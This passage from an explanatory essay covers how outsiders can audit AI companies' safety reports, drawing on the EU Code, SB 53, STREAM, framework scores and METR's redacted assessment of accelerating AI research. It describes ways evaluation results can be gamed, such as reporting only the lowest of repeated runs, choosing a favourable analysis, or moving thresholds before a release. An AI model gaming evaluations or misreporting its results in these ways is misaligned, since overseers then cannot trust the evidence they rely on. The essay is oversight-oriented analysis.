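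2. When did the company set the threshold? A change shortly before a release is suspicious, especially if it lets the new model through. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, one of which took effect about two weeks before Claude Mythos 5 came out. Frequent revision may only mean that a company is learning, so the auditor should apply the old threshold to the new model and see whether the verdict changes.

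3. Could the test have shown anything worse? The sign of trouble is a saturated test, one on which models already score near the top. Anthropic disclosed in August that its most concrete tests of AI research had begun to "saturate", as Benzinga (2026) reported. An auditor should worry more about a company that keeps citing such a test without mentioning the problem.

4. How hard did the testers try? The auditor should look for missing elicitation details: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were switched on, the tools, the number of attempts and the time allowed. Without them, a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer.

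5. Has the company used "no evidence of misuse" as if it were evidence of no misuse? Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find nothing wrong. They can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 conversations are harmful, which still allows nearly 10,000 in every million. If they would recognise only half of the harmful ones, the limit doubles.

6. Why did the grade move? The model, the evidence, the definition of the grade or the list of harms may have changed, and a company that doesn't say which has left out the reason. An unchanged grade for a much stronger model deserves the same question. The auditor can ask the company to grade its previous model again under the current rules.

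7. Who disagreed, and how long did they have? If the last results arrived the day before launch, nobody had time to interpret them. A report on a hard judgement that records no disagreement is also suspicious, because experts in this field disagree about most things.

A poor answer to the first question makes the other answers harder to use. An auditor can't tell whether a grade changed for a good reason if nobody knows what it meant before.

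### What rules and standards require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a layered report. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or a score. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", so a signatory can meet this part of the Code with the kind of verdict readers find hardest to interpret.

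The Code is stricter about the model report, which signatories send to the EU's AI Office. They have to explain why they consider the risk acceptable, including their safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, as in the "what would change this" line of the invented page. They also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This deadline works like an expiry date. The public may see only a summary. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

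California's SB 53 requires developers to publish more, but it is less specific about how to estimate risk and doesn't require them to give probabilities. Large developers must publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which helps answer the auditor's second question.

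New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

A company that wants to follow both the EU Code and California's SB 53 can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written as if by an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the EU Code, with additions from SB 53 and existing company policies. It includes sections on what a model report should contain and when to update the report.

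STREAM is voluntary and much more detailed. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and drew up 28 questions about how a developer reports its chemical and biological benchmarks. Many are basic, such as how many items a test has and who graded the answers. Others would change what readers could do with a report, by having developers state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would prove their conclusion false, whether they registered that in advance, and how they expect the next models to score.

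STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A company could answer all 28 questions perfectly about a test that measures nothing useful, though outsiders could then tell that the test was uninformative. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three came out before the standard, so the comparison is a baseline for measuring progress and can't show whether developers follow STREAM now.

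### How the companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
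| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap between the median company and the combined best practice is widest for governance. This may be because companies can borrow ways of assigning responsibility from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. But few companies had borrowed these governance practices. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

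Even the companies' best practices combined scored only 39 percent on risk analysis. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero for looking for risks outside their fixed categories. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had a good reason to revise a commitment or was backing away from it.

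The scores measure how well companies' written promises match practice in other industries. They don't show whether a company keeps its promises, and a careful company with a vague document would do badly. The grading also required judgement, so Stelling and colleagues published the score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 pairs of company and criterion. A company that disputes its score of 18 percent can see which grades produced it. Some of the frameworks have changed since. Anthropic's score, for example, predates the policy the company adopted in February 2026.

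### Evidence the public can't see

Some evidence has to stay private. Anthropic says this is because it could help people misuse a model or could be commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. STREAM recommends that the developer show hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the public report.

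METR's November 2026 assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can disclose even when commercial secrets are involved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

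Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR could also state its main conclusions about risk freely. Because Anthropic removed so much of the best evidence, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. METR publicly estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

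The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A reader who saw only "1.9, from 1.5 to 2.8" would have thought the public evidence much firmer than it is. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on the removed evidence, so the public can't fully check it.

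Readers lost more on the question of causes. METR thought AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but much of its reasoning was among the redactions. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

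Outsiders can dispute such conclusions but can't settle the dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument uses a simple model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 46 percent. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would have a strong incentive to buy that extra computing power, and that the progress it adds shouldn't be credited to AI. Someone could reply that AI still caused the purchase. The disagreement would then be partly about what "due to AI" means, but both sides would need Anthropic's records to find out how much computing power for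 experiments grew.

People also reached different answers from the same evidence about whether a threshold had been met. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if a year brings as much progress as two years would have before, and AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company's answer in August was "not yet", but that in early November it told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Progress between August and November may explain part of the difference. The rest comes from turning an estimate close to two into a yes or no. Tadepalli's objection matters less here than it seems, since a share somewhat below half could still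 be "substantial".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster. If he is right, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was assessing. Keeping them secret also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

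For each redaction, an evaluator can usually still say what kind of evidence is missing, why the company removed it, which conclusion it supports, how much that conclusion depends on it, and who has seen it. METR supplied much of this. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions by working separately and publishing only whether it reached the same ones. This would partly answer Cotra's objection that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The judgements would still be opaque, but two evaluators working separately are less likely to make the same careless mistake.

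### When a bad score is expensive

If a score can delay a release or require costly safeguards, the company has a reason to adjust it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Such cases show that companies sometimes manipulate or obscure unfavorable results, but not how often they do so.

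In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago schools by searching test results for suspicious patterns of answers and for sudden jumps in scores that faded the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary school classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they did.

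The most relevant study for AI is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

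AI developers can often choose among defensible methods, so they have less need to falsify results, and none of this shows that they do. METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted a figure below two could have found one without lying. Repeated tests create the same opportunity. The model described earlier, which solves 60 percent of tasks but needs only 10 successes out of 20 to set off an alarm, fails to set it off about 13 percent of the time. If its developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 34 percent. This is why STREAM's reporting criteria include the number of runs, and why a developer should choose its method of analysis before seeing the results.

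Developers have adopted part of the Gujarat remedy. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But it still chooses who evaluates it and decides what they may publish, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if it takes no money. A regulator could assign evaluators at random from an approved list and have a second team repeat a few tests without warning. The regulator could also collect results from many models and companies and check whether suspiciously many scores fall just below the alarm threshold.
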